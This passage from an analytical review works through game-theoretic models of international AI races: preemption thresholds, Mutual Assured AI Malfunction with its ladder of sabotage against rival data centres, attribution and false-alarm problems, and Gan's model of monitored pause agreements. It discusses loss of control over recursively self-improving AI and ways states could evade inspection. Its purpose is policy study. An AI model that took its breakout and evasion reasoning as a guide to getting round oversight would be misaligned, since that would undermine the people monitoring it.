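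If the loser keeps part of the prize, Tan's preemption threshold rises to I/[(1 − 2h)s], where h is the loser's share. With h at 30 percent, it rises from 1.25 to about 3.1. That is still far below the survival threshold when D is 100, so the suicide region would shrink at the bottom but not disappear. Governments' beliefs about the advantage matter more here than its true size, because a state that wrongly believes the winner takes everything will behave as if h were zero.

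### What verification could and could not change

Tan expects monitoring to calm the early stages of a race. If inspectors can show that a rival is years from being able to deploy AGI, r is close to zero for that period, and a state can use the survival threshold and continue its safety research. But once monitoring shows that the rival is nearly ready, a lagging state may rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat.

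The model's own formula for unequal safety weakens this last prediction. Suppose the laggard's system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and the leader's has an 80 percent chance. With D at 100, going first is better for the laggard only if V is at least 62, because its haste would make ruin much more likely. It would rush at lower values of V if it thought ruin only slightly worse than defeat or distrusted the leader's precautions. Credible evidence of those precautions could therefore prevent a last-minute sprint and reduce the saviour premium, but evidence of progress alone might provoke the sprint.

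Tan proposes changing the payoffs, because inspection cannot alter the fact that ruin falls on both states or that the winner takes the prize. A state that deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate would forfeit a deposit. The deposit would have to be 2D to make the state weigh both states' losses, and Tan concedes that nobody could pay this if D is global ruin. Alternatively, the winner could promise to share its gains. In the earlier example, a promise of 40 percent would close the suicide region if D were 10, and a promise of about 49 percent would close it if D were 100. Auditors could check a certificate, but they could not establish in advance that a state with a decisive advantage would keep its promise to share.

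Roussel and colleagues leave verification out of their equations, but their payoffs show where it would help. If two equal states face a W of 1, a σ of 0.1 and a C of 5, they are in the trust world, and each will pause if it is at least 20 percent confident that the other will. Inspectors would then mainly provide reassurance. If C is 1 instead, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a detection probability of about 24 percent is enough to deter cheating, provided that the victim returns to the race in time.

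In the subversion world, detecting that the laggard is racing does not deter it. With a lead of 0.2 and C at 2, the frontrunner prefers to pause even when it knows that the laggard is racing, so its threat to resume is not credible. Some other penalty would be needed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point but find few concrete proposals for enforcement. Inspectors also cannot observe C, since it reflects how much a government fears losing control. A state could exaggerate that fear to encourage its rival to stop.

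Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about inspections. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and to separate from the rest of the economy, and that verification has succeeded in the past under these conditions. Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the opposite category, as hard to distinguish and hard to separate. Katzke and Futerman's description might fit a dedicated government project in its own data centres, but not a company that trains ever stronger commercial systems on the same chips that serve its customers. Such a company could reach superintelligence without ever starting a separate project.

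Rendall and colleagues expect even a workable regime to be temporary, because algorithms will improve. They have more hope for joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if attempts to limit development fail. Shared safety methods would raise s whichever state deployed first. With D at 100, raising s from 0.8 to 0.95 would lower the survival threshold from 26.25 to about 6.3. This would shrink the suicide region without requiring either state to prove that it had stopped development.

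## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterrence by threatened sabotage

In Tan's model and that of Roussel and colleagues, states can race or hold back, but they can't interfere with each other's projects. In practice, a government that expected to lose could try to sabotage its rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to use this threat as a deterrent, an approach they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

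### The proposal

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, great powers, mainly the United States and China, threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that seems about to give its owner dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has to fear a rival's superintelligence whether the rival keeps control of it or loses control.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and design their successors. AI that only assists human researchers doesn't count. A recursion could set off an intelligence explosion, and people would have the least oversight of the research when its results mattered most.

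Responses form a ladder. Spying comes first, followed by covert interference with training runs, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, puts nuclear strikes at the top and expects each step to be less likely than the one below it. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose ways to keep the stand-off stable. Governments should tell each other what they would find intolerable and how they would respond. They should build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and avoid hardening them so heavily that sabotage becomes impossible. Inspections, eventually with help from AI, would distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services.

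Deliberate vulnerability is in tension with another part of their strategy, keeping powerful AI away from terrorists. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because that would prevent foreign governments from monitoring the companies and push those governments towards physical attacks. But model weights that a foreign intelligence service can steal may also be easier for a criminal group to get.

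Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default regime, meaning that states will behave this way whether or not anyone plans it, and they advise governments to maintain it. Delaney separates the descriptive claim, that Chinese threats or attacks will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone, from the normative claim that slow joint progress under threat of sabotage is the safest likely path. States might well sabotage each other, but planning around that could still leave them worse off.

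### Solving the game backwards

Let A be the leading state and B its rival. A decides whether to proceed towards superintelligence or halt. If it proceeds, B decides whether to sabotage the project or tolerate it. If B sabotages it, A decides whether to retaliate or accept the damage. Suppose that both know all the payoffs and that sabotage works 80 percent of the time.

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
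|---|---|---|
| A halts | 0 | 0 |
| A proceeds and B tolerates it | 10 | −10 |
| B's sabotage works and A accepts it | −5 | −1 |
| B's sabotage fails and A accepts the attempt | 10 | −11 |

Retaliation would lower A's payoff by another 3 and B's by another 12 without restoring the project, so at the last move A accepts the damage. B expects this and chooses sabotage, which gives it −3, over tolerating the project, which gives it −10. A expects B to choose sabotage, so its expected payoff from proceeding is 0.8(−5) + 0.2(10), or −2. Halting gives A 0, so A halts and B never has to carry out its threat.

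More generally, let z be the probability that sabotage works, V what A gains from dominance, K what A loses if B wrecks its project, L what B loses if A dominates, and c the cost of sabotage to B. If A will accept the damage, B's threat is credible when

zL > c,

and it deters A when

z ≥ V/(V + K).

In the example, the threshold for deterring A is a two-thirds chance that sabotage works. If it worked only 60 percent of the time, B's threat would still be credible, because B would carry it out, but it would fail to deter A, because the gamble of proceeding would be worth 1 to A.

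Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation argued that the threat of sabotage adds little, because a state loses its programme whether it halts the programme or has it sabotaged. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a similar point. On this argument, K in the formula is zero and the threshold rises to 1, so A would proceed if sabotage had any chance of failing.

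Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that threats can still steer a determined rival away from the riskiest methods. Suppose A has a slower route that keeps people in charge of the research, and that this route is worth 3 to A and B would tolerate it. Even if K is zero, the fast route is worth only 0.2(10) = 2 to A when B sabotages it, so A takes the slow one. The reply works if B can tell the routes apart and doesn't sabotage the slow one. Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that MAIM may slow or redirect a race without stopping it.

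It also matters that the restraint is mutual, because halting is worth 0 to A only if B halts as well. If A expected B to use the time to overtake it, leaving A with a payoff of −4, A would prefer the −2 from proceeding under threat. Delaney expects that a China frightened enough to attack American projects would also accept limits on its own projects. If it did not, its attacks would probably lead the United States to escalate.

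### The threat of retaliation

The solution above depends on A's last move. Once B has wrecked the project, a war will not bring it back, so A has reason to accept the loss. Leaders may still retaliate, out of anger or to discourage further attacks, and they can commit to retaliating in advance. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

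If B thinks A will retaliate with probability ρ, and retaliation would cost it H, sabotage is worthwhile when

zL > c + ρH.

Suppose H is 100, making war ten times as bad for B as domination. B will then attack only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 7 percent. If B considers domination as bad as war, so that L is also 100, it will attack at any chance below 79 percent. MAIM's supporters assume that B considers the two equally bad, while its critics tend to assume that B considers war much worse. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia would not take comfort in American assurances of peaceful intent, which is plausible. But a government can distrust such assurances and still prefer a possible future defeat to an immediate risk of nuclear war.

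Delaney estimates probabilities for a similar chain of conditions. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three conditions hold is therefore about 25 percent.

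These are one researcher's judgements, and the product is sensitive to them. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives 15 percent, and raising each by ten gives 39. The chain also leaves out the case highlighted in the game, in which the United States expects sabotage and halts before any occurs. Delaney acknowledges that his conditions together affect whether the United States would race at all, but his second condition requires actual attacks. The chance that the threat has some restraining effect could therefore be higher than his figure.

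### Shifting power and preventive war

Political scientists have a general theory of why a state attacks a rival that has not yet become dangerous. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is wasteful, two states should prefer to divide whatever they dispute according to who would probably win. The bargain can fail if one state is growing stronger, because it cannot commit to honouring today's terms once it has the power to demand better ones.

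For example, suppose B has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today. The goods in dispute are worth 1 now and 9 over the rest of the future. A war would permanently settle who owns them and reduce B's payoff by 1, so war now is worth 0.5(10) − 1, or 4, to B. If B waits, A builds superintelligence, B's chance of winning falls to 10 percent, and B can expect only a tenth of the future goods, or 0.9. Even if A gives B all of today's goods, B gets only 1.9 from peace. B therefore attacks, although both states would prefer a binding promise that A cannot make.

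If B's chance fell only to 40 percent, peace could be worth up to 4.6 to B, and it would not go to war. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power, since a state that rises slowly can compensate its rival along the way. MAIM adds the option of sabotage, which harms B less than war would. If sabotage could hold B's chance at 50 percent and reduced its payoff by only 0.2, B would get 4.8. That is more than the 4.6 it could get from peace, so the fall to 40 percent would now lead B to attack, though with sabotage rather than war.

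In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro treat the shift in power as the result of a decision to arm. If the rival can see that decision in time and would rather attack than let the state arm, the state never arms and no war follows, as in the solved game above. War becomes possible when the rival sees the decision only imperfectly. A state may then risk arming in secret, and its rival may attack a state that it wrongly suspects of arming. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which Coe and Vaynman trace to Saddam Hussein's fear of inspectors.

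In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash apply such ideas to AI and set out the variables that push a state towards preventive attack. They think an attack is far less likely than Hendrycks and colleagues do. According to the newsletter Import AI, they also find that belief in powerful AI makes an attack more likely. Advisers who explain to leaders what superintelligence could do might therefore encourage the restraint that MAIM's supporters hope for, or they might provoke a war.

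It is also unclear when the danger would peak. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), to which Fearon contributed, considers whether the greatest risks lie in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. By Fearon's and Powell's reasoning, the danger is greatest just before a large shift in power, while an attack could still prevent it.

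### Red lines for a gradual technology

AI progress has no obvious equivalent to a nuclear launch, a single event that everyone recognises. Wildeford and Delaney expect the leading state to exploit this by "salami slicing", or advancing in steps too small to provoke anyone. Suppose full automation of AI research takes ten steps, each of which reduces B's security by 1, and sabotage works 80 percent of the time but brings B an expected loss of 2. Trying to stop one step has an expected benefit of only 0.8, so a government that judges each step separately never acts. Trying to stop all ten at the outset would have had an expected benefit of 8, which exceeds the expected loss.

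A red line is meant to solve this by tying the response to the total. Hendrycks and Khoja say disruption would clearly be warranted if a large fleet of AIs were designing the next generation without human help. They also say deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no one has shut down the power grid.

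That example is weaker than it looks, because rivals may have other reasons to leave the grid alone. AI development also differs because a company that hands more and more of its research to AI may pass the point its rivals fear without anyone deciding to cross it. The generals were vague about how much damage would bring a nuclear response, but a government that shuts down another country's power grid knows it has attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja do accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, and they expect talks between governments to make the threshold more precise over time.

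Abecassis raised a different difficulty, that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving B too little time to respond after seeing A cross the line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections run from months to years, and that states could agree on earlier lines if the process proved faster. But earlier lines would forbid more ordinary research, and crossing them would be harder to distinguish from the AI-assisted work that every leading company already does.

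How near this red line is remains a matter of judgement, but Wang, a co-author of the proposal and now chief AI officer at Meta, thinks it is close. *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he wrote on X in November 2026 that models were "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research". An executive's forecast is not evidence that any project has crossed the line, but a foreign intelligence service would have to assess a statement like this.

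### What an alarm is worth

B can act only on what its intelligence services tell it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold sees this as MAIM's main weakness. In his example, American analysts notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. They might also miss a real advance that came from better algorithms and left no trace in chip purchases. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised officials in Washington in January 2025 partly for that reason.

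A hypothetical warning system assesses a rival 1,000 times. The rival is at the threshold in 5 percent of these assessments, and the alarm sounds in 90 percent of those cases and 10 percent of the others.

| | Alarm sounds | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival at the threshold | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Rival not at the threshold | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32 percent, are true. False alarms outnumber true ones because the rival is below the threshold far more often than at it. If the rival were at the threshold in just 1 percent of cases, only about 8 percent of alarms would be true. Silence is more reliable, since the rival is at the threshold in 5 of the 860 quiet cases, or about 0.6 percent.

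Whether B should act on such an alarm depends on the step it is considering. In the original game, sabotage saves B an expected 8 if the danger is real, so acting on an alarm with a 32 percent chance of being right gains B about 2.6, before subtracting what B loses by taking the step. Covert interference, which loses B 1, is worthwhile. A physical attack, which loses B an expected 4 once it counts the risk of war, would need at least 50 percent confidence. This favours escalating gradually, starting with the steps that lose B the least. But those steps would fall mostly on harmless projects, whose owners would resent the interference.

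False alarms also weaken deterrence by exposing A to sabotage even when it halts. Suppose B sabotages A whenever the alarm sounds, and A loses 5 even if B hits an ordinary data centre. Proceeding is then worth −0.8 to A, and halting is worth −0.4 instead of 0. A still does better to halt, but by only 0.4 instead of 2. If the false alarm rate rose above 20 percent, A would do better to proceed, because the risk of being sabotaged despite halting would be too high.

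A second alarm based on independent evidence with the same error rates would raise the chance that the danger was real from 32 to 81 percent. Two agencies relying on the same satellite images wouldn't provide independent evidence. Waiting for confirmation also uses up time to respond, and Arnold's AI Frontiers essay argues that a government afraid of a rapid breakthrough may not wait. Its rival knows this and has reason to strike first. Schelling described the same spiral in nuclear crises.

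Repeated assessments make the problem worse. If B assessed a harmless rival every month, with an independent 10 percent chance of error each time, it would have a 72 percent chance of at least one false alarm within a year. False alarms would still be possible even if deterrence worked perfectly. Avenhaus's inspectors face the same problem, but their alarms lead to an investigation, whereas an alarm under MAIM can lead to an attack.

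Hendrycks and colleagues recommend transparency to reduce the risk of attacking ordinary data centres by mistake. Better spying is a poor substitute for transparency. The AI Frontiers essay notes that spies who can monitor a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too, and that either side may spread false information to look weaker than it is. Monitoring by consent, the subject of Gan's model, would avoid some of these problems.

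### Whether sabotage would work

Hendrycks and Khoja believe AI projects are easy to disrupt. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that builders can't easily put them underground. Chip supply depends on a few vulnerable producers, and most AI companies have weak security. Better protection would take time and money away from research, so even a rival that continued despite the threat would slow down.

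Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would work, because a state can rebuild a data centre, move a training run, spread it over several sites or put it in a hardened facility. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr go further, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Proponents and critics of sabotage are partly talking about different attacks. Corrupting one training run might need only a single well-placed agent, while destroying a country's capacity to train large models would be an act of war on a huge scale.

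Much therefore depends on how long the damage lasts. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. An attack that delayed the leader by six months would erase a lead of that size, which might be all B wanted. A commenter on their essay similarly argues that the gap between rivals matters more than either's absolute level, so stealing a model's weights could count as an attack under MAIM.

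Holding a rival back for long could require repeated attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will provide "some years" to build something more stable. If each attack gives six months of delay, three years takes six successful attacks. If each attack has a 10 percent chance of provoking serious retaliation, the chance of at least one such response is about 47 percent. MAIM can provide years of delay at an acceptable risk only if the threat usually deters rivals and attacks are rare.

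### Deterrence when nobody knows who attacked

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features of MAD that MAIM lacks or may lack, including clear attribution of an attack and confidence that retaliation will succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison with MAD is only a teaching aid. They say MAD relies on retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on disabling a project before it succeeds, and they liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Their correction is fair, but the United States and China could each answer an attack with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have. In the game, H was small in the Iranian case but could be enormous between great powers.

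They also argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since a state that expects sabotage will hesitate even if it can't tell who would be responsible. This is partly true in the game. If A cannot identify B, A is less likely to retaliate, so ρ falls and B's threat becomes more credible. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want to use early sabotage to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous failure in a training run can't convey that, and engineers may mistake it for an ordinary fault.

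Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky analyse the general problem in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020). In their model, several potential attackers face one defender, who sees only an imperfect signal of who attacked and wants to punish only the guilty party. Aggression by one attacker encourages the others to attack, because the defender suspects them less.

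Suppose A has two rivals, B and C, and forensic evidence points to the actual attacker 70 percent of the time. If B and C are equally likely to attack, evidence against C is right 70 percent of the time. If B becomes three times as likely to attack as C, the same evidence against C is right only about 44 percent of the time. If A retaliates only against a rival that is probably guilty, it will now spare C, so C can attack more freely.

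In their model, better information doesn't always help the defender. Fewer false alarms strengthen deterrence, but detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can weaken it. Committing in advance to a retaliation policy helps, although the best policy is not always to retaliate more after every signal. For MAIM, whatever makes sabotage hard to punish makes the threat against a dangerous project more believable, but it also exposes harmless projects to attack. A third country might sabotage an American project in the hope that the United States would blame China.

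### Threats, pledges and resilience

The RAND critics worry most that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for a moment that nobody can define. Mazarr quotes this warning from the earlier paper in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and builds an alternative on it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs threaten peace in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that clear escalation ladders and inspections would reduce the danger.

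They are right only if governments would consider attacking each other's AI projects anyway. Mazarr reports that so far they do not seem to be considering it. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Wildeford and Delaney add that governments regard training AI as normal and bombing data centres as outrageous. A campaign to reverse those attitudes might prepare states for a crisis or cause one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930, which shows that norms can change but not that they will change before the crisis.

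Mazarr proposes that the United States and China pledge not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also disperse and protect its data centres, keep up with the other and prepare its society for AI-enabled attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise favour resilience over restricting the pace of AI.

This is close to the opposite of MAIM, which relies on data centres remaining vulnerable. Suppose dispersal cuts the chance of successful sabotage from 80 to 10 percent. In the original game, B's expected benefit from sabotage then only equals the loss from attempting it, so B has no reason to try. But B still loses 10 if A becomes dominant. If B would lose 8 by fighting a full war but have a 90 percent chance of preventing A's dominance, B now prefers war. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries such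 as Russia might turn to preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's best systems.

Mazarr can answer that L is nowhere near 10. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country absolute power. If he is right, Powell's condition for preventive war does not hold and resilience is safer than threats. But if progress can suddenly accelerate, protected data centres leave a frightened rival with only its most dangerous options. The dispute over MAIM is therefore largely about how fast AI progresses and how fast governments believe it does.

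Even someone who accepted the forecast could reject the policy. Delaney compares a war, a negotiated slowdown and an American race that China does nothing to stop. He values each of the two peaceful outcomes by multiplying the chance that researchers make AI safe by the worth of the future that follows. Suppose that a slowdown raises that chance from 50 to 80 percent, and that someone values a future shared with China at 80 percent of one led by the United States. The slowdown is then worth 0.64 and the race 0.5. If nuclear war is worth 0, MAIM is better than the race as long as its risk of nuclear war is below about 22 percent. Someone with the same preference for an American-led future who thought a slowdown would not make AI safer would reject MAIM even if it carried no risk of war.

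The proposal's executive summary, which Hendrycks reposted in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, dismissed voluntary industry pauses as unable to change governments' pursuit of military advantage through AI. By late 2026, Wang was emphasizing changes by the industry itself. In his November post, he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" and called on the whole industry to leave its default path, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months and Mark Zuckerberg's call for companies to devote most of their computing power to customers. Neither step threatens another country, but a foreign government cannot independently confirm how Meta divides its computing power.

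## A pause agreement solved as a game: Gan's model of 2026

Rivals could agree to inspect each other's AI projects instead of sabotaging them. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out when two countries would both find such an agreement worth joining and keeping. He presents the result as a test for Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China.

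### Plan A

The nonprofit AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 in *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that it offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the scenario, the two governments make a deal in 2029, pause development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040; without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

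Neither government trusts the other, so each needs to know where the other's chips are. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, explains how this would work. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. By the plan's estimate, 98.5 percent of existing chips could be tracked down. Until 2035, development would continue under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same rate.

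The essay gives several reasons for not holding AI back longer than a decade or two. Agreements collapse, as New START did when it expired in 2026. The missing 1.5 percent of chips could eventually train a dangerous system, and better chips and algorithms will one day make a small hidden cluster enough. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If the annual risk is constant, the chance over a five-year pause is about 29 percent.

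### How long a follower needs to catch up

Gan's model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

Let a be the speed of the follower's own research, δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and G the gap when the leader halts. If a stays constant, the follower draws level after

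T* = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. Suppose the gap is 100 units, δ is 13.2 percent and a is 3.4 units a month. The follower starts out closing 16.6 units a month, and at that speed it would need six months. But it slows down as there is less left to learn from the leader. It closes 69 units in the first six months and needs another six for the remaining 31.

In the full model, the follower's own research accelerates as computing power grows and AI helps with the work. Gan chooses the inputs so that catching up still takes 12 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project. Diffusion then accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. That share follows from the assumed lag and catch-up time, and nobody has measured it.

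A leader can therefore pause alone for up to 12 months before the follower overtakes it. In the simulations, such a pause lowers the global probability of catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent if safety research continues. A joint pause can last longer, and lowers the probability to 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36. These figures assume that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from the other's programme. If the second country also finishes its programme, a 24-month joint pause leaves the probability at 79 percent, compared with 99 percent for a race.

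Some forms of restraint backfire when the rival is racing. A monthly ceiling on the leader's risk raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader mainly in the late stages, letting the follower catch up when the systems are most dangerous.

### The moves and the payoffs

The game covers the decisions at one public review of the agreement. The leader proposes how intensively the two countries will monitor each other, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, each country pays for the monitoring in advance and then decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or secretly advance. When only one advances, monitoring may reveal this within the response window. The compliant country then chooses whether to restart its programme or keep waiting.

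Survival is worth 1 to each country, and sole control of the technology is worth another 4. The two countries share control equally if both pause or both race. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| Outcome | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
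| A country's own breakout succeeds (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| The rival's breakout succeeds (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The order is that of a prisoner's dilemma, and because R exceeds S, the threat to restart is credible.

### The least monitoring that deters and the most that countries will buy

Let m be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of findings per month when there is a violation to find. Findings arrive at random, so the chance of discovering a cheat within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). As in the basic pausing game, this has to be at least (T − C)/(T − R) to deter. Solving for m gives the lower bound on monitoring:

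m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w.

The upper bound comes from the decision to join. If each unit of monitoring costs a country η, the agreement is worth C − ηm to it, and refusing is worth R. The country joins only if

m ≤ (C − R)/η.

An agreement is possible when the lower bound does not exceed the upper one for either country. If there is a range to choose from, both countries prefer the cheapest monitoring that deters.

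With the baseline payoffs, ln(2.2/1.5) is 0.383. The response window at the start of the pause is 12 months, so deterrence requires at least 0.383/12, or 0.0319, findings a month. At that rate, a breakout has a 32 percent chance of being discovered in time. Gan sets the unit cost at 27, so the countries will pay for at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. The required rate equals this maximum when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs more than either country gains from the pause.

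### Why the window shrinks

During a joint pause, the gap in capability stays the same but computing power keeps growing. Gan assumes it doubles every six months. Because research has diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only once a year. A follower that starts cheating in the second year has the same gap to close as one that starts on the first day, but at least twice the research capacity.

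| Start of the breakout | Response window | Monitoring needed per month | Cost to each country | Payoff after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| Month 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| Month 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| Month 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| Month 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The required chance of discovery is 32 percent throughout, but monitors have less and less time to achieve it. The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last date the agreement holds. By month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but both countries would do better to refuse the agreement and race, which has a payoff of 1.0.

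A fixed safety margin would not account for this change. *AI breakout time*, for example, bases a pause on the Iran deal's one-year standard. In Gan's example, monitors who took ten months to discover a breakout begun in month 12 would be within that year, but the follower would already have overtaken the leader. Gan suggests a detection standard that tightens over time, or an earlier restart. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds it still unclear what should determine when countries relax their limits. They could use the date when the response window is forecast to reach its critical length.

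### What moves the date

Gan varies the inputs to see how long the agreement would last in other circumstances.

| Change from the baseline | Last date at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes one month | Month 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
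| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 41 percent of the follower's initial progress | Month 2.5 |
| The follower has the leader's computing power and no diffusion | Never holds |
| Equal rivals, with a six-month lead decisive | Never holds |
| Equal rivals, with a 12-month lead decisive | Month 12.4 |
| The leader would get 55 percent of control in a race | Month 10.8 |
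| Both countries do the same safety research | Month 25.5 |

The example assumes a 36-month pause. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8, when too little of the pause remains for a breakout to succeed.

The catch-up time falls by roughly a quarter of a month for each month of the pause, so an extra month of restart time ends the agreement about four months earlier. Some of the delay in restarting could be political. A critique whose title also begins *AI 2040* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing power but gives them no procedures for making decisions. A government that had to settle whether an alarm was real before acting would lose some of the time it has to respond.

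Closer rivals have less time because a follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader. If it has as much computing power as the leader and starts six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would reduce the critical window to 3.45 months, so an agreement that was impossible at the original cost could at least begin.

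If the rivals are equal in capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. The response window as originally defined is then zero, and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Gan therefore also considers a breakout in which the cheater wins only after building up a lead. If that lead must equal the progress made in the first 12 months of full-speed development, the agreement can start and holds until month 12.4. A US-China agreement might be closer to this case than to the baseline, depending on how much of China's progress comes from its own research.

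The most useful term that Gan adds to the agreement requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, assuming inspectors can verify this. In the simulations, this cuts the risk remaining after a 36-month joint pause by 32 percent, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the game, which raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting and the countries will pay more for monitoring, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months. The improvement disappears if verifying the research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

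### Successful breakouts

A 32 percent chance of discovery deters a country that weighs its payoffs as Gan assumes, but if the country tries a breakout anyway, it succeeds 68 percent of the time. More monitoring would lower that figure, but even if both countries spent their entire gain from cooperation on monitoring at the start of the pause, a breakout would still succeed about 51 percent of the time. Reducing this to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings a month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains. The unit cost of monitoring would have to fall from 27 to below 8 for the gain to cover this.

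A small misjudgement could cause a breakout attempt. Suppose a government thinks a successful breakout is worth 4 instead of 3.2. It then values an attempt at about 3.05 under the planned monitoring, and prefers it to compliance, which is worth 2.5. If its rival had known of this belief, the two could not have reached an agreement, because the monitoring needed to deter an attempt costs slightly more than the gain from cooperation, even on the first day.

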